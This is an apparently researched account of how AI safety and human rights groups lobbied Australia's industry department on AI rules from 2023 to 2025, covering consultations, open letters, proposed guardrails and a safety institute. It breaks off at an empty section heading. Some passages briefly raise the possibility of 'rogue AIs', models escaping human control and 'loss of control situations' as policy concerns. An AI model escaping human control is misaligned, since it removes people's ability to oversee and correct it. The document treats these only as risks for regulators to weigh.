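# How AI safety and human rights groups campaigned for AI rules at Australia's industry department, 2023 to 2026

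## The 2023 consultation and the first open letter

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources led the Australian federal government's work on artificial intelligence from 2023 until mid-2026. Two sets of groups tried to influence the rules it was drafting. Australians for AI Safety and the charity Good Ancestors wanted the government to plan for the chance that AI could cause a catastrophe. The Human Technology Institute (HTI) and the Australian Human Rights Commission (AHRC) wanted legal protection for people whose jobs, loans or welfare payments depend on an AI system's output. The government had been consulting on AI since March 2022, according to a ministerial briefing that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) later released. All four groups took part in the consultation that began on 1 June 2023.

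Australian consultations usually run in three steps. A department publishes a discussion paper, which sets out a problem and ends with a list of questions. Anyone may answer with a written submission, and the department posts the non-confidential ones online. The government then publishes a response describing what it heard and what it plans to do. An interim response is a provisional version that contains more plans for further work than decisions. None of these documents is legally binding, because new legal duties require legislation. So in the first years of this campaign, a change of wording from one document to the next was often the only result a group could point to.

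### The groups and their two concerns

Good Ancestors, then called Good Ancestors Policy, described itself in *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), a submission to a state inquiry, as a charity "dedicated to reducing existential risk". Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or comparable, permanent ruin. Australians for AI Safety is a less formal campaign that gathers signatures for letters. The charity said in *Safe and Responsible AI*, its account of the consultation, that it had volunteered support and expertise to the campaign and that its chief executive, Greg Sadler, had acted as a campaign spokesperson. Neither organisation named its funders in that account or in the letter's media release.

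HTI is a research and policy institute within the University of Technology Sydney, a public university. The AHRC is an independent body created by an act of parliament and funded mostly from the federal budget. These two groups also overlap. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, HTI's submission (Davis, Farthing and Santow, 2023), acknowledges that two of its authors had been responsible for the AHRC's 2021 proposal for an AI safety commissioner, an office almost identical to the one the submission recommends. So when two of the four groups made the same request, they had not always arrived at it separately.

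People worried about catastrophic risk focus on the AI model itself, because a sufficiently capable one might help someone build a weapon, or might itself escape human control, whatever its developers intended. Their evidence in 2023 was partly early laboratory findings and partly forecasts. People worried about high-risk settings focus on how AI is used, since software that is harmless when it sorts parcels may do serious harm when it helps a judge decide on bail. Their evidence was largely harm that people had already suffered. Testing models before release and agreements between countries are remedies suited to catastrophic risk, while harm in high-risk settings calls for duties on the organisations that use AI and a way for affected people to complain.

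### The discussion paper

The department asked 20 questions in its June 2023 paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, with answers due by 26 July. The paper's stated purpose was "to identify potential gaps in the existing domestic governance landscape" (quoted in the law firm summary *Mind the Gap*, Cornwalls, 2023). Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science, released it together with a scientific report on generative AI (Husic, *Safe and responsible AI*). The department made a prominent economic case, citing a McKinsey estimate that AI and automation could add $1.1 trillion to $4 trillion to Australia's economy by the early 2030s (HRM, *Australia needs better AI regulation, says Human Rights Commission*).

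The department sought comment on a draft scheme for managing AI risk. An organisation would judge the impact of its AI system against broad descriptions, place the system in a tier, and apply the controls listed for that tier. "High risk" meant impacts that were "systemic, irreversible or perpetual", and the department gave two examples, surgical robots and self-driving cars that make decisions in real time. Both are built for one task, but a general-purpose model such as the one behind ChatGPT can be used for thousands, so it has no obvious place in such a scheme.

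The digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia objected in its submission, *Safe and Responsible AI* (2023), that the scheme had no "unacceptable risk" tier and so no way to prohibit a use outright. The safety campaign objected to the omission of catastrophic risks. Bridget Loughhead, who had attended a community forum in Melbourne, called it disappointing that the government could publish 42 pages "without mentioning the main thing people are talking about". The department had conceded that the extent of the risks from advances in AI "remains uncertain", but it did not discuss what the worst of them might be. Good Ancestors later said that the 2024 successor paper, which proposed ten guardrails, showed "a substantial increase in maturity" over the 2023 paper.

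### The open letter and the minister's phrase

The letter to Husic came out on 21 July 2023, to go by a radio report that Mulheron (2023) made that day, five days before the original deadline for submissions. Zan (2023), announcing it on a discussion forum for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good), listed its four requests:

- recognise the catastrophic and existential risks of AI
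- address uncertain but catastrophic risks alongside the known ones
- work with other countries on international governance
- support research into AI safety.

These requests were modest. The signatories did not ask for a statute, a licensing scheme or a new agency, and Sadler said they wanted safety to be "part of the mix, not ignored". The accompanying media release, Australians for AI Safety's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, presented the signatories as a cross-section of Australian AI expertise. It named one of them, Richard Dazeley, a professor of artificial intelligence at Deakin University, who wanted regulation that would force AI developers to be open about how their models work. The campaign also pointed to testing bodies in Singapore and Europe and similar plans in Britain. It came closest to requesting a safety institute at the launch when it noted that Australia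 had yet to propose a national lab of this kind.

Sadler criticised the minister more sharply, saying that Husic kept ignoring the possibility of catastrophic or existential harm and had dismissed it as "darkly negative". The campaign did not say when or on what occasion Husic used those words. Mulheron repeated them but cited the campaign's spokesperson, so the quotation rests on the campaign's account, which doesn't show what Husic was replying to.

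The question of extinction risk came up most directly in a television interview with Husic on the day the discussion paper appeared, published as *Interview with David Koch, Sunrise, Seven Network*. Koch opened by reading out a joint statement in which leading AI experts had called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI". Husic answered that there was a community concern about whether the technology was "getting ahead of itself". Asked to run through the risks, he talked about automated decisions and Robodebt, a government scheme begun in 2015 that compared people's tax records with the income they had declared to the welfare agency and automatically sent out debt notices, many of them wrong. He did not ridicule the extinction warning, at least on that occasion, but he never returned to it. Instead he discussed a harm he knew well, which was also the one the human rights bodies cared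 about most.

One supporter of the letter, commenting under Zan's post, thought it "essentially certain" that, on its current course, Australia would be a sceptical voice in any international negotiation on AI. Less than four months later, Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risk from the first global AI Safety Summit, held in Britain.

### Good Ancestors' submission and workshops

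Good Ancestors also made its own submission, which went further than the letter. First, it repeated the letter's recommendation that the government acknowledge potential catastrophic and existential risks. Second, it recommended widening risk management to cover existing harms such as misinformation and algorithmic bias, worse versions of them that might follow, and new dangers such as "rogue AIs". Third, it wanted the government to lead in international agreements on the full range of risks. Fourth, it asked for money for safety research, more AI expertise inside government, and an Australian AI lab that would assess models and build safe ones. Fifth, it wanted the law to hold people accountable for harm their AI caused, so that those injured had access to justice. The second and fifth recommendations would also have suited a human rights submission.

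The charity also held workshops in Brisbane, Perth and elsewhere for members of the effective altruism and AI safety communities who wanted to write their own submissions. Attendees learned how the process worked and received evidence and policy ideas to draw on. About 50 people had attended by the letter's launch. The organisers reported that, in feedback given before the deadline, around 75 per cent said they were likely or very likely to make a submission, and around 70 per cent said they would have been unlikely or very unlikely to do so without the workshop. These figures do not show how many submissions the workshops produced.

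### What HTI and the AHRC asked for

Writing for HTI, Davis and colleagues made six recommendations. They wanted a national regulatory strategy for AI; a stocktake of reforms that earlier official reviews had proposed and governments had mostly left unanswered; an analysis of gaps in the law, starting with the greatest dangers to people; an independent AI Commissioner to advise government, regulators and business; an assurance framework (a structured process for checking AI projects) for private companies; and an Australian AI Act. The Act would provide a framework for other reforms rather than a complete code. It would define key terms, establish the commissioner and let the minister make detailed rules. HTI advised against copying the text of the European Union's draft AI Act but wanted Australians to have equivalent protection.

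HTI defined an AI system's risk by its likely impact on people's existing legal rights, including human, consumer, employment and property rights, and by its wider effect on Australia's democracy. The level of risk depended on how severe and how likely the harm was. HTI gave an unwanted soft drink advertisement as an example of a mild harm and racial discrimination in a home loan application as an example of a severe one. A severe but unlikely risk should still count as serious, though less serious than one that was both severe and likely. Read literally, that rule could cover catastrophic risk, which those campaigning on it describe as severe but unlikely, but HTI did not make that argument. Its discussion of the large models behind generative AI dealt with consumer, competition, privacy and copyright law.

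The AHRC's submission, *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2023), made 47 recommendations and covered topics from brain-computer interfaces to deepfakes. Its main proposals were an AI-specific statute, to fill the gaps left after a review of existing law, and an AI Safety Commissioner as an independent statutory office. The commission cited the EU's proposal as an example of such a statute, and was more favourable to it than HTI was. It also wanted the government to tell people when AI had played a material part in a decision about them, to stop using AI for administrative decisions where nobody could give reasons, and to carry out a human rights impact assessment before adopting an AI system for these decisions. It wanted a moratorium on facial recognition in decisions with serious consequences for individuals until a dedicated law was in place.

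Its recurring threshold for those consequences was a decision with a "legal, or similarly significant, effect" on a person. Robodebt was the main example. The AHRC cited a mother's evidence to the royal commission into the scheme that her son had taken his own life hours after learning of a $2,000 debt. Electronic Frontiers Australia pointed out that Robodebt had involved no artificial intelligence. It drew the opposite conclusion about legislation and called for enforcing and strengthening general laws, which cover conduct whatever technology is used, before writing new ones for AI.

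The AHRC's safety commissioner would have focused on human rights, building up regulators' skills, watching trends and issuing guidance on complying with the law. Good Ancestors' lab would have examined the AI models themselves. A government could have created either one without the other.

### Gradient Institute's two objections

A submission from Gradient Institute, an independent nonprofit that does technical research on AI safety and ethics, also discussed frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023) divided AI risk by its cause into application risk, which arises when a system is put to a particular use, and development risk, which is present in the model before anyone uses it. They argued that the department had handled application risk badly and overlooked development risk.

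Gradient objected to the tiers because one AI system can pose several kinds of risk, each at a different level. A system might be very likely to discriminate but very unlikely to spread misinformation, and a control that reduces one risk may not reduce the other. Assigning a single risk level would therefore require some businesses to take expensive and useless measures while leaving other dangers unaddressed. Gradient preferred that existing regulators update the rules for their own sectors, with help from a new expert body.

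The objection about frontier models took up most of the submission. As developers trained these models with more computing power, the models gained new abilities that developers had not designed and often could not predict. Some could be dangerous, and McCalman and colleagues cited research on chemical weapons, pandemic agents and cyberattacks. Testing could not prove that a model lacked such an ability, because nobody could foresee how it would respond to every new prompt. They therefore argued that rules on use would come too late, and that developers should have to show a model was safe before releasing it, as drug makers do. They urged Australia to lead work on international standards and then apply them at home.

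This gave the department a version of the safety campaign's case that included a mechanism and a regulatory precedent. It also showed why even strict rules for high-risk settings could miss the danger, because the duties they impose begin only after someone has chosen a setting in which to use the AI.

### The interim response of January 2024

The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted over 500 submissions, more than 20 per cent of them from individuals, and said this showed "that citizens care about safe and responsible AI". Another 345 people had attended virtual town halls and over 200 had joined roundtables. If all 35 people from the charity's workshops who said they intended to make a submission (70 per cent of 50) had done so, they would have made up about a third of the hundred or so individual submissions.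 That would be a sizeable share for one charity, but it is an upper limit because some may not have sent one.

In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (Australian Government, 2024), the government accepted that existing law probably did not prevent harm from AI before it occurred. It named high-risk uses and frontier models as two weak points. It said its immediate focus was considering mandatory safeguards for "legitimate, high-risk settings". It recognised "the need to consider specific obligations" for frontier models, but otherwise looked to work with other countries because developers were building these systems overseas.

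| Request | Who made it | The government's position in January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise catastrophic and existential risk | Open letter, Good Ancestors | Referred to "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI" |
| Address it alongside known risks | Open letter, Good Ancestors | Listed it with high-risk uses and near-term harms, but put high-risk settings first |
| Work on international governance | Open letter, Good Ancestors, Gradient Institute | Promised to carry out its Bletchley commitments and support an international scientific report |
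| Support AI safety research | Open letter, Good Ancestors | Announced no safety research fund; the budget items it listed were for business adoption, the National AI Centre and graduate training |
| Create an Australian lab to assess models | Good Ancestors | Noted that Britain and the United States were setting up safety institutes; promised none |
| Regulate the development of frontier models | Gradient Institute | Would consider specific obligations |
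| Pass an AI Act | HTI, AHRC | Left open whether to amend existing laws or write a new one |
| Appoint an independent commissioner | HTI, AHRC | Set up a temporary expert group; a permanent body "may be considered in future" |
| Create an assurance framework for companies | HTI | Asked the National AI Centre to develop a voluntary AI Safety Standard with industry |
| Give people notice of AI decisions, and reasons | AHRC | Would consult on telling users when AI is in use; no commitment on reasons |

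The campaign had the most success with the government's language. The government had published 42 pages without discussing catastrophe, but now it wrote of risks to humanity. It is much harder to say whether the letter caused this change. The phrase appears in a principle about being a trusted international partner, directly after a promise to be consistent with the Bletchley Declaration, which Australia had signed in November 2023 alongside the EU and 27 other countries. The Bletchley summit explains the wording at least as well as the letter does. Officials also recorded that many submissions to the consultation had stressed "highly capable and potentially dangerous frontier models", and that submissions had raised the risk of "catastrophic and unforeseen harms". But Gradient Institute and members of the public had also made submissions, and the government did not single out any of the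 four groups in the body of its response.

HTI and the AHRC came closer to getting an actual policy, but the department had favoured a risk-based approach in its own discussion paper before either of them wrote. The definition of high risk did change. The 2023 paper had referred to systemic and irreversible impacts, while the government now said the definition would take in "individual safety, individual rights and national security". HTI had argued for a test based on rights, but the European and Canadian proposals that the government summarised in the same document were also based on safety and rights, so officials could have taken the idea from abroad.

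Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons called the response "light on detail" in *Australian Government interim response on the regulation of AI*. At the press conference, a journalist asked why the new safety standard would be voluntary. Husic had just said that the government had "taken the concerns around AI seriously". This nearly matched the open letter's request to him, but the phrase is too common to trace to any source. His written announcement, *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, dealt with high-risk settings and did not mention frontier models. In the part of the briefing that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released in 2026, officials also summarised the interim response as a commitment to consider mandatory safeguards in high-risk settings.

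## The proposed guardrails and the push for a safety institute, 2024 to May 2025

In 2023, Good Ancestors asked for an Australian AI lab, among other requests. During 2024, the safety campaign's main request became a national AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their dangers.

### What Australia signed at Seoul

The campaign based much of its case on the AI Seoul Summit, held on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit. Australia attended with 27 other countries and the European Union. Australia agreed to a declaration, a ministerial statement and a Statement of Intent on the science of AI safety (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024).

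Over the following year, the campaign described these documents in increasingly strong terms. *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, a media release by Australians for AI Safety from later in 2024, reported that participants had committed to "create or expand" safety institutes. By May 2025, the group was telling the new ministers, in *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts*, that Husic had promised at Seoul to create an Australian one.

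That goes further than the Statement of Intent or the department's account of the summit. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, which the UK Government published in 2024, leaders "commend the collective work to create or expand" public bodies of this kind and share an ambition to develop an international network. This praise does not oblige a government to found its own institute. The department did announce one definite step, that Australia would join the network, with the department coordinating. HTI's home university, the University of Technology Sydney (2025), later also described the 2024 commitment as one to join the network.

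The campaign could fairly argue that Australia should build an institute because a country without one would have little to offer a network of them, but this doesn't show that Husic had promised to build one. The campaign also said repeatedly that Australia was the only signatory yet to deliver, but its releases did not explain what counted as delivery for France, Germany and Italy, which had endorsed the same Statement of Intent.

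### Evidence to the Senate

Later in 2024 the campaign took its request to a Senate select committee examining the adoption of AI. In a joint submission through Australians for AI Safety, more than 40 Australian experts called for an institute so that Australia could learn from, and contribute to, international work on systems that "approach or surpass human-level capabilities". They argued that it was unacceptable to wait for an accident before learning lessons about such powerful technology. A later campaign release, *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was more specific. It described a well-funded, independent body that would test frontier models, research risks and advise government, but did not include any power to block a model's release.

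Sadler told the committee that the government would not get the economic growth it hoped for from AI unless Australians believed it was making the technology safe. Soroush Pour, who also testified, said an institute would help create a powerful export industry. His company, Harmony Intelligence, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, so he presumably stood to gain from such an industry. Lee Hickin of Microsoft also saw value in Australia joining the network of institutes.

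After hearing what Canada and Britain spent on their AI safety institutes, the independent senator David Pocock said, "That seems very doable to me". He later recommended an institute for Australia, but neither major party took a position on it, as the campaign noted in *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025).

### The September 2024 proposals paper

In January 2024 the government promised to consider mandatory safeguards. On 5 September the department set out possible safeguards in its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. Husic (2024), in *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, announced the paper alongside a Voluntary AI Safety Standard and said "we're starting to put those protections in place", although only the voluntary standard took effect that day.

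A temporary expert group had advised the department. The research centre ADM+S, in *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024), credited the group with leading the proposal's development and named Bill Simpson-Young of Gradient Institute among its members. Edward Santow, HTI's co-director, was also a member. HTI and Gradient could therefore reach officials through the group as well as through written submissions, which makes it harder to attribute a change to any single document.

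The department proposed two routes by which AI could count as high-risk. Where an AI system had a known or foreseeable use, an organisation would weigh the possible harm to:

- a person's human rights
- their physical or mental health or safety
- their legal position, or something similarly significant
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law.

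It would then consider how severe and extensive the harm might be. Software that scanned CVs and decided who was suitable for a job would be high-risk, but a program that filled in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be.

The AHRC had used the test of a legal or "similarly significant" effect throughout its 2023 submission, but the department traced the test to the European Union's data protection law. The footnotes are better evidence of the commission's influence. Officials cited the submission there as evidence at least three times, mainly on bias and discrimination, although they did not credit it with the design of the guardrails.

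General-purpose models would qualify by the other route. Their developers cannot foresee every use, and the department warned that by the time a risk became foreseeable, "it may be too late to apply preventative measures". Gradient had made much the same argument a year earlier. The department proposed applying the guardrails to all such models. Its definition, adapted from a Canadian bill, covered any model, large or small, that could be used or adapted for a variety of purposes. It asked the public whether another test would work better, such as one based on computing power or the advice of a scientific panel.

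The department also discussed the dangers it had left out in 2023. One of its reasons for preventive regulation was the "potential for catastrophic harm, such as via weaponisation", and it compared AI with chemicals and pharmaceuticals, which governments regulate despite great uncertainty about the harm they might do. It was more cautious about AI agents escaping human limits, writing that the "severity and likelihood of potential loss of control situations remains unclear". The signatories of the 2023 letter had asked for this kind of acknowledgement. But in this part of the paper the department relied heavily on an international scientific report that governments had commissioned at the Bletchley summit, so the summit again explains the change at least as well as the letter does.

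The guardrails themselves were ten duties, which the department would divide between developers, who build or adapt AI, and deployers, who use it to provide a product or service. These organisations would have to:

1. publish an accountability process, with clear roles and a plan for obeying the rules
2. identify risks and reduce them
3. secure their systems and check the quality and origin of their data
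4. test models before release and monitor them afterwards
5. keep meaningful human oversight
6. tell people when AI affects a decision about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when AI has generated content
7. give affected people a way to complain or challenge an outcome
8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. assess and certify their own compliance, or have someone else do it.

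Most of these guardrails would suit a bank's lending software as well as a chatbot, but their details included duties aimed specifically at frontier AI. Under the fourth guardrail, developers of general-purpose models would have to test them adversarially, by deliberately trying to draw out dangerous abilities. Under the ninth, anyone training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous abilities would have to disclose the training run to the Australian government.

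The guardrails' legal force would depend on which of three options the government chose. It could add them to existing laws sector by sector, which would be familiar to business but slow, and would leave gaps wherever a regulator lacked the power or the will to act. It could pass framework legislation containing common definitions and duties, which would bind nobody until parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Or it could pass an AI Act with an independent regulator. The department conceded that an Act might duplicate existing rules, but of the three options it would most clearly apply to the developers of AI models, whom many existing laws do not cover.

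### Four weeks of replies

Submissions closed on 4 October, and the department had published 275 of them by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility*, a law firm's summary (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). The charity Good Ancestors Policy responded alone and complained that the four-week window had left no time to coordinate a joint submission from Australians for AI Safety.

The charity supported the proposal's broad direction and thought duties such as finding and managing foreseeable risks could make a real difference if they applied to the leading AI companies. It objected to imposing a single set of duties on every model, developer and deployer, which it expected to produce "overregulation, underregulation, or both". A small business adapting a modest model might face paperwork designed for a frontier laboratory, and the laboratory might face only general checks suited to small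 businesses. The charity attached a comparison of how the EU and Canada defined high-risk and general-purpose AI. It also urged Australia to be "courageous" and write domestic rules that would shape behaviour overseas, where developers build most highly capable models.

Farthing, Perry and colleagues (2024), writing for HTI, did not say whether AI-specific legislation was the right approach. They assumed the government wanted to go ahead, and they suggested improvements. HTI had recommended an AI Act in 2023, but it now thought either framework legislation or an Act would work if carefully drafted. It wanted to base the definition of high risk on a list of human rights already in Australian law, and to weigh an AI system's likely benefits as well as its harms. It also proposed two more guardrails: a plan for safely retiring high-risk systems and a duty to consult the people they affect.

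HTI focused mainly on what should happen after something went wrong. It proposed that whoever was responsible for making a decision using AI be presumed legally liable for its effects unless they could show otherwise. Someone who already had grounds to sue could add a breach of the guardrails to their case. HTI also opposed a blanket exemption for defence and national security bodies, which the department had proposed to treat separately.

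The AHRC was firmer about the form of the law, supporting an AI Act in *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024). It again asked for an independent commissioner to enforce the rules, educate the public and advise business. It wanted some uses banned outright, including social scoring and sexual deepfakes, and repeated its call for a moratorium on facial recognition. It also pointed out that the ten guardrails did not expressly require anyone to consider human rights, and proposed adding this to the duty to manage risk.

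All three organisations were willing to work with binding duties that apply before harm occurs. HTI also shared some of Good Ancestors' concern about who should do what, and asked for a clearer division of responsibilities between developers and deployers. But Good Ancestors wanted the rules to focus on the few companies building the most powerful AI, while HTI's ten recommendations and the AHRC's eight concentrated on rights, remedies and prohibited uses, and none singled out frontier models. Good Ancestors also wanted longer to respond, while the AHRC, which had made 38 recommendations in 2021, most of which had not been implemented, wanted a timetable for legislation.

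Other replies were more concerned with innovation. The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) supported clear, risk-based rules, but wanted them flexible enough for the AI industry to innovate and grow. The Menzies Research Centre, a think tank, objected in principle to preventive duties on developers in its submission, *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). It thought they would "crush innovation", and compared them to "banning the development of fast cars because drivers might speed".

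The department had argued in its paper that suitable guardrails would support innovation, because low public trust was slowing AI adoption. It acknowledged that record-keeping can be a heavy burden for small firms and suggested letting them keep less detailed documents. It also noted that a business using someone else's model often cannot inspect or change it, so only the developer can deal with some risks. ASIC (2024), the corporate regulator, agreed that existing law likely had gaps, particularly at the development stage, and supported preventive rules.

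These replies make a good case for imposing duties on developers of powerful models, but they do much less to justify the same duties for every general-purpose model, however small, which was the weakness Good Ancestors had pointed to.

### The open letter of March 2025

The government had still not introduced a bill when Australians for AI Safety launched its next open letter on 24 March 2025, ahead of a federal election. The signatories asked the next government for an AI safety institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails. HTI and the AHRC had asked for an AI Act in 2023, and the safety campaign had now adopted that request.

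The signatories compared AI with aviation. They argued that strict safety rules had let airlines flourish because passengers trusted the aircraft, and that Australians were hesitant about AI because nobody had yet given them similar reasons to trust it. The comparison is a useful answer to the claim that regulation must slow an industry down, but it is less useful as a guide to what an institute could do. Inspectors know what an aircraft is for and what failure looks like, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use, and Gradient had argued in 2023 that no amount of testing could prove one free of dangerous abilities. Aviation also became safe partly because people investigated crashes, and the experts had warned the Senate against learning from disasters with advanced AI.

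The campaign backed the analogy with opinion polls. In *The $600 Billion Question* (2025), it cited the University of Queensland's *Survey Assessing Risks from AI*, which Alexander Saeri, Michael Noetel and Jess Graham published in March 2024. In that survey, 9 in 10 Australians supported a new regulatory body for AI and 8 in 10 thought preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority.

The campaign's releases did not give the sample size or the full questions, and they described one result inconsistently. In 2024 the campaign reported that the 8 in 10 respondents thought "AI risk" was a global priority, but in 2025 it described the same result as being about extinction. People can easily agree that preventing extinction matters, whether or not they think it is likely. A question about what the government should focus on is more informative. The campaign reported that most people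 answered "preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes", but this is hard to interpret without the list of alternatives.

The survey's three researchers were also close to the campaign. Zan's 2023 announcement of the first letter listed Saeri, with a Good Ancestors email address, as one of two contacts for people who wanted to stay involved. In April 2025 the campaign quoted him in support of stronger safeguards and described him as a university researcher. It also put Graham on the expert panel for its online town hall. It did not name any of the three as a signatory of the 2025 letter, though it named only a few of the hundreds who signed. The survey's figures are therefore not independent support for the campaign, though these ties do not make them wrong.

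A separate survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that only a third of Australians trusted AI systems and more than three-quarters wanted stronger regulation. That supports the case for rules in general but is less relevant to catastrophic risk. Neither result shows that new rules would make people use AI more, which the aviation argument depends on.

The department had also used the Queensland survey. Its proposals paper cited Saeri and his co-authors for the statement that the community expects governments to keep AI safe and secure. Officials had therefore drawn on work by someone with ties to Good Ancestors, though for a statement that HTI or the AHRC could equally have made.

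### The scorecard and the new ministers

Good Ancestors coordinated the election campaign. In *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*, the organisers wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had chosen requests that were realistic in Australian politics. They also cited forecasts of roughly a 40 per cent chance of a hung parliament, in which no party has a majority and small parties and independents can bargain. The scorecard showed voters where parties and candidates stood on the two requests. It was also partly meant to collect commitments from those who might be bargaining after the election.

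By 30 April the Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party of Australia and Trumpet of Patriots had fully backed both requests, as had Pocock and other independents. The Libertarian Party generally opposed them as "government schemes". The Coalition criticised Labor for holding roundtables and commissioning reports instead of acting, but took no clear position on an institute or an Act. Labor had not committed itself either. The campaign said tens of thousands of people used the scorecard, but this does not show that it affected anyone's vote.

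Labor won a majority in May, so the bargaining never happened. Husic lost the industry portfolio to Tim Ayres, and the campaign delivered the letter to Ayres on 14 May, his first day as minister. It was also sending a copy to Andrew Charlton, the new assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy. Alongside the letter, the campaign promoted a Good Ancestors white paper with the further recommendations that Australia host the next international AI summit and revise the voluntary safety standard.

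## The safety institute is created and the guardrails are dropped, May 2025 to April 2026

Within seven months of Ayres receiving the open letter, the government had agreed to a safety institute and decided to rely on existing laws instead of an AI Act. The Productivity Commission, the federal government's independent adviser on economic policy, had made the public case against new rules in August 2025.

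### The Productivity Commission's advice

Treasurer Jim Chalmers had asked the Productivity Commission to find ways of raising productivity through data and digital technology. In its interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the commission estimated that AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3 per cent over ten years, though it acknowledged considerable uncertainty. It worried that badly designed regulation would reduce the gain. It recommended that the government finish reviewing existing laws for gaps, write AI-specific rules only as a last resort, and pause the mandatory guardrails until the reviews were complete.

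The commission sorted high-risk uses by the kind of law each needed. It thought existing law, perhaps with amendments, could deal with some uses, and gave privacy as an example. Others needed a new law that applied regardless of the technology, such as the 2024 ban on sharing sexual deepfakes without consent. Only the remaining uses would need rules written for AI. The guardrails, however, would cover all of these uses, so a company might have to prove the same thing to two authorities. The medical devices regulator, for instance, had found close parallels to all ten guardrails in the rules it already enforced.

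The commission also objected to classing general-purpose models as high-risk by default, because this might cover most commercial chatbots even if existing laws worked well. It disputed the department's claim that guardrails would give businesses certainty, because untested rules that overlapped with older ones might create uncertainty until courts had interpreted them. Australia imports much of its AI, so the commission thought the country had good reason to be a "regulation taker" and keep in step with larger economies, few of which had passed AI-specific laws.

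The point about duplication is convincing for medical devices, which already have a specialist regulator, but much less so for general-purpose models, which have none. The four public reviews the commission listed dealt with health care, medical devices, consumer law and copyright. Even with all four finished, the government would have known little more about whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon.

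### How the groups replied

Good Ancestors tried to do the missing review itself. It asked 64 experts whether current government measures were adequate against five threats from general-purpose AI. Large majorities thought they were inadequate against all five, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). Eighty-six per cent thought they were inadequate against the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The experts' top priority was models that give people dangerous capabilities, and 42 per cent thought these could cause more than 1,000 Australian deaths or $20 billion in damage a year without effective regulation.

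The casualty estimates are opinions, gathered by a charity that was already campaigning for an AI Act. Its finding that no regulator had responsibility for general-purpose models was more useful, because anyone can check it against the law. Sadler, the lead author, accepted that existing regulators were best placed to handle AI in medical devices and aviation. But he compared making Australian businesses responsible for flaws inside a developer's model to telling drivers to install their own airbags.

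Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, replied for the AHRC in *Embedding human rights into AI laws is good for business* (Finlay 2025). She called the guardrails "targeted and proportionate" and again supported an AI Act. She warned that a review of gaps "must not become an excuse for inaction", and pointed to the "cripplingly slow" pace of privacy reform.

HTI agreed with the commission that Australia should prefer technology-neutral law where possible. However, Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025), in *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, thought a comprehensive search of Australian law for gaps would be enormous and unnecessary. They wanted a quick review of the most serious harms while the government continued to develop the guardrails. In 2024 they had been willing to accept either framework legislation or an AI Act, but they now recommended framework legislation. This legislation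 would include a method for assessing risk, and other laws could depart from it where there was reason to. HTI called this a "third way" between a permissive approach and detailed legislation like the European Union's.

Davis and colleagues also complained that the commission had estimated AI's benefits, at $116 billion over ten years, but not the cost of its harms. They cited Robodebt as a warning. The government had expected the scheme to save $1.7 billion, but it led to $2.4 billion in payouts. HTI acknowledged that Robodebt was not an AI system, so the figures show what careless automation can cost but are weak evidence of how often AI will fail in the same way. Each side could argue that its approach would encourage investment by providing certainty. The commission quoted Westpac, a bank worried about overly burdensome rules, while HTI cited its own forthcoming research, which found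 that regulatory ambiguity delayed adoption.

Unlike all three, Gradient Institute (2025) told the commission that the most urgent step was "not necessarily to impose broad, mandatory regulations today". It wanted a national body to research, monitor and measure AI's capabilities and risks, so that the government would know enough to make sensible policy. Good Ancestors was still asking for both an institute and an Act that month, in *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit*. Gradient's submission gave ministers a respectable argument for creating the institute before legislating.

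By 20 August the government was preparing to drop its plans for dedicated AI legislation, according to Startup Daily's *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (2025). Labor MPs were reportedly split. Husic, now a backbencher, continued to argue for an Act, while Ayres spoke of "an Australian approach".

### The white paper's other requests

Good Ancestors had asked for more than an institute and an Act. In its *Australian AI Policy White Paper* (2025), which it publicised in May, it made six recommendations for that year, most of them matters for the industry department:

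- launch an AI safety institute
- recruit leading Australian AI experts working overseas to the government's expert panel
- introduce an AI Act with a flexible definition of high-risk systems
- add specific guidance on advanced AI to the voluntary safety standard
- bid to host the AI summit after India's
- invest in computing infrastructure, using Australia's clean energy.

For later years, it proposed a global treaty that could cap AI capabilities, a much bigger request than any in the open letters.

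The charity had wanted the voluntary standard to go beyond general principles, but on 21 October the department published guidance that replaced the ten voluntary guardrails with six essential practices. On its page for the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), the department described the new version as "updated and simplified".

### The announcement and its supporters

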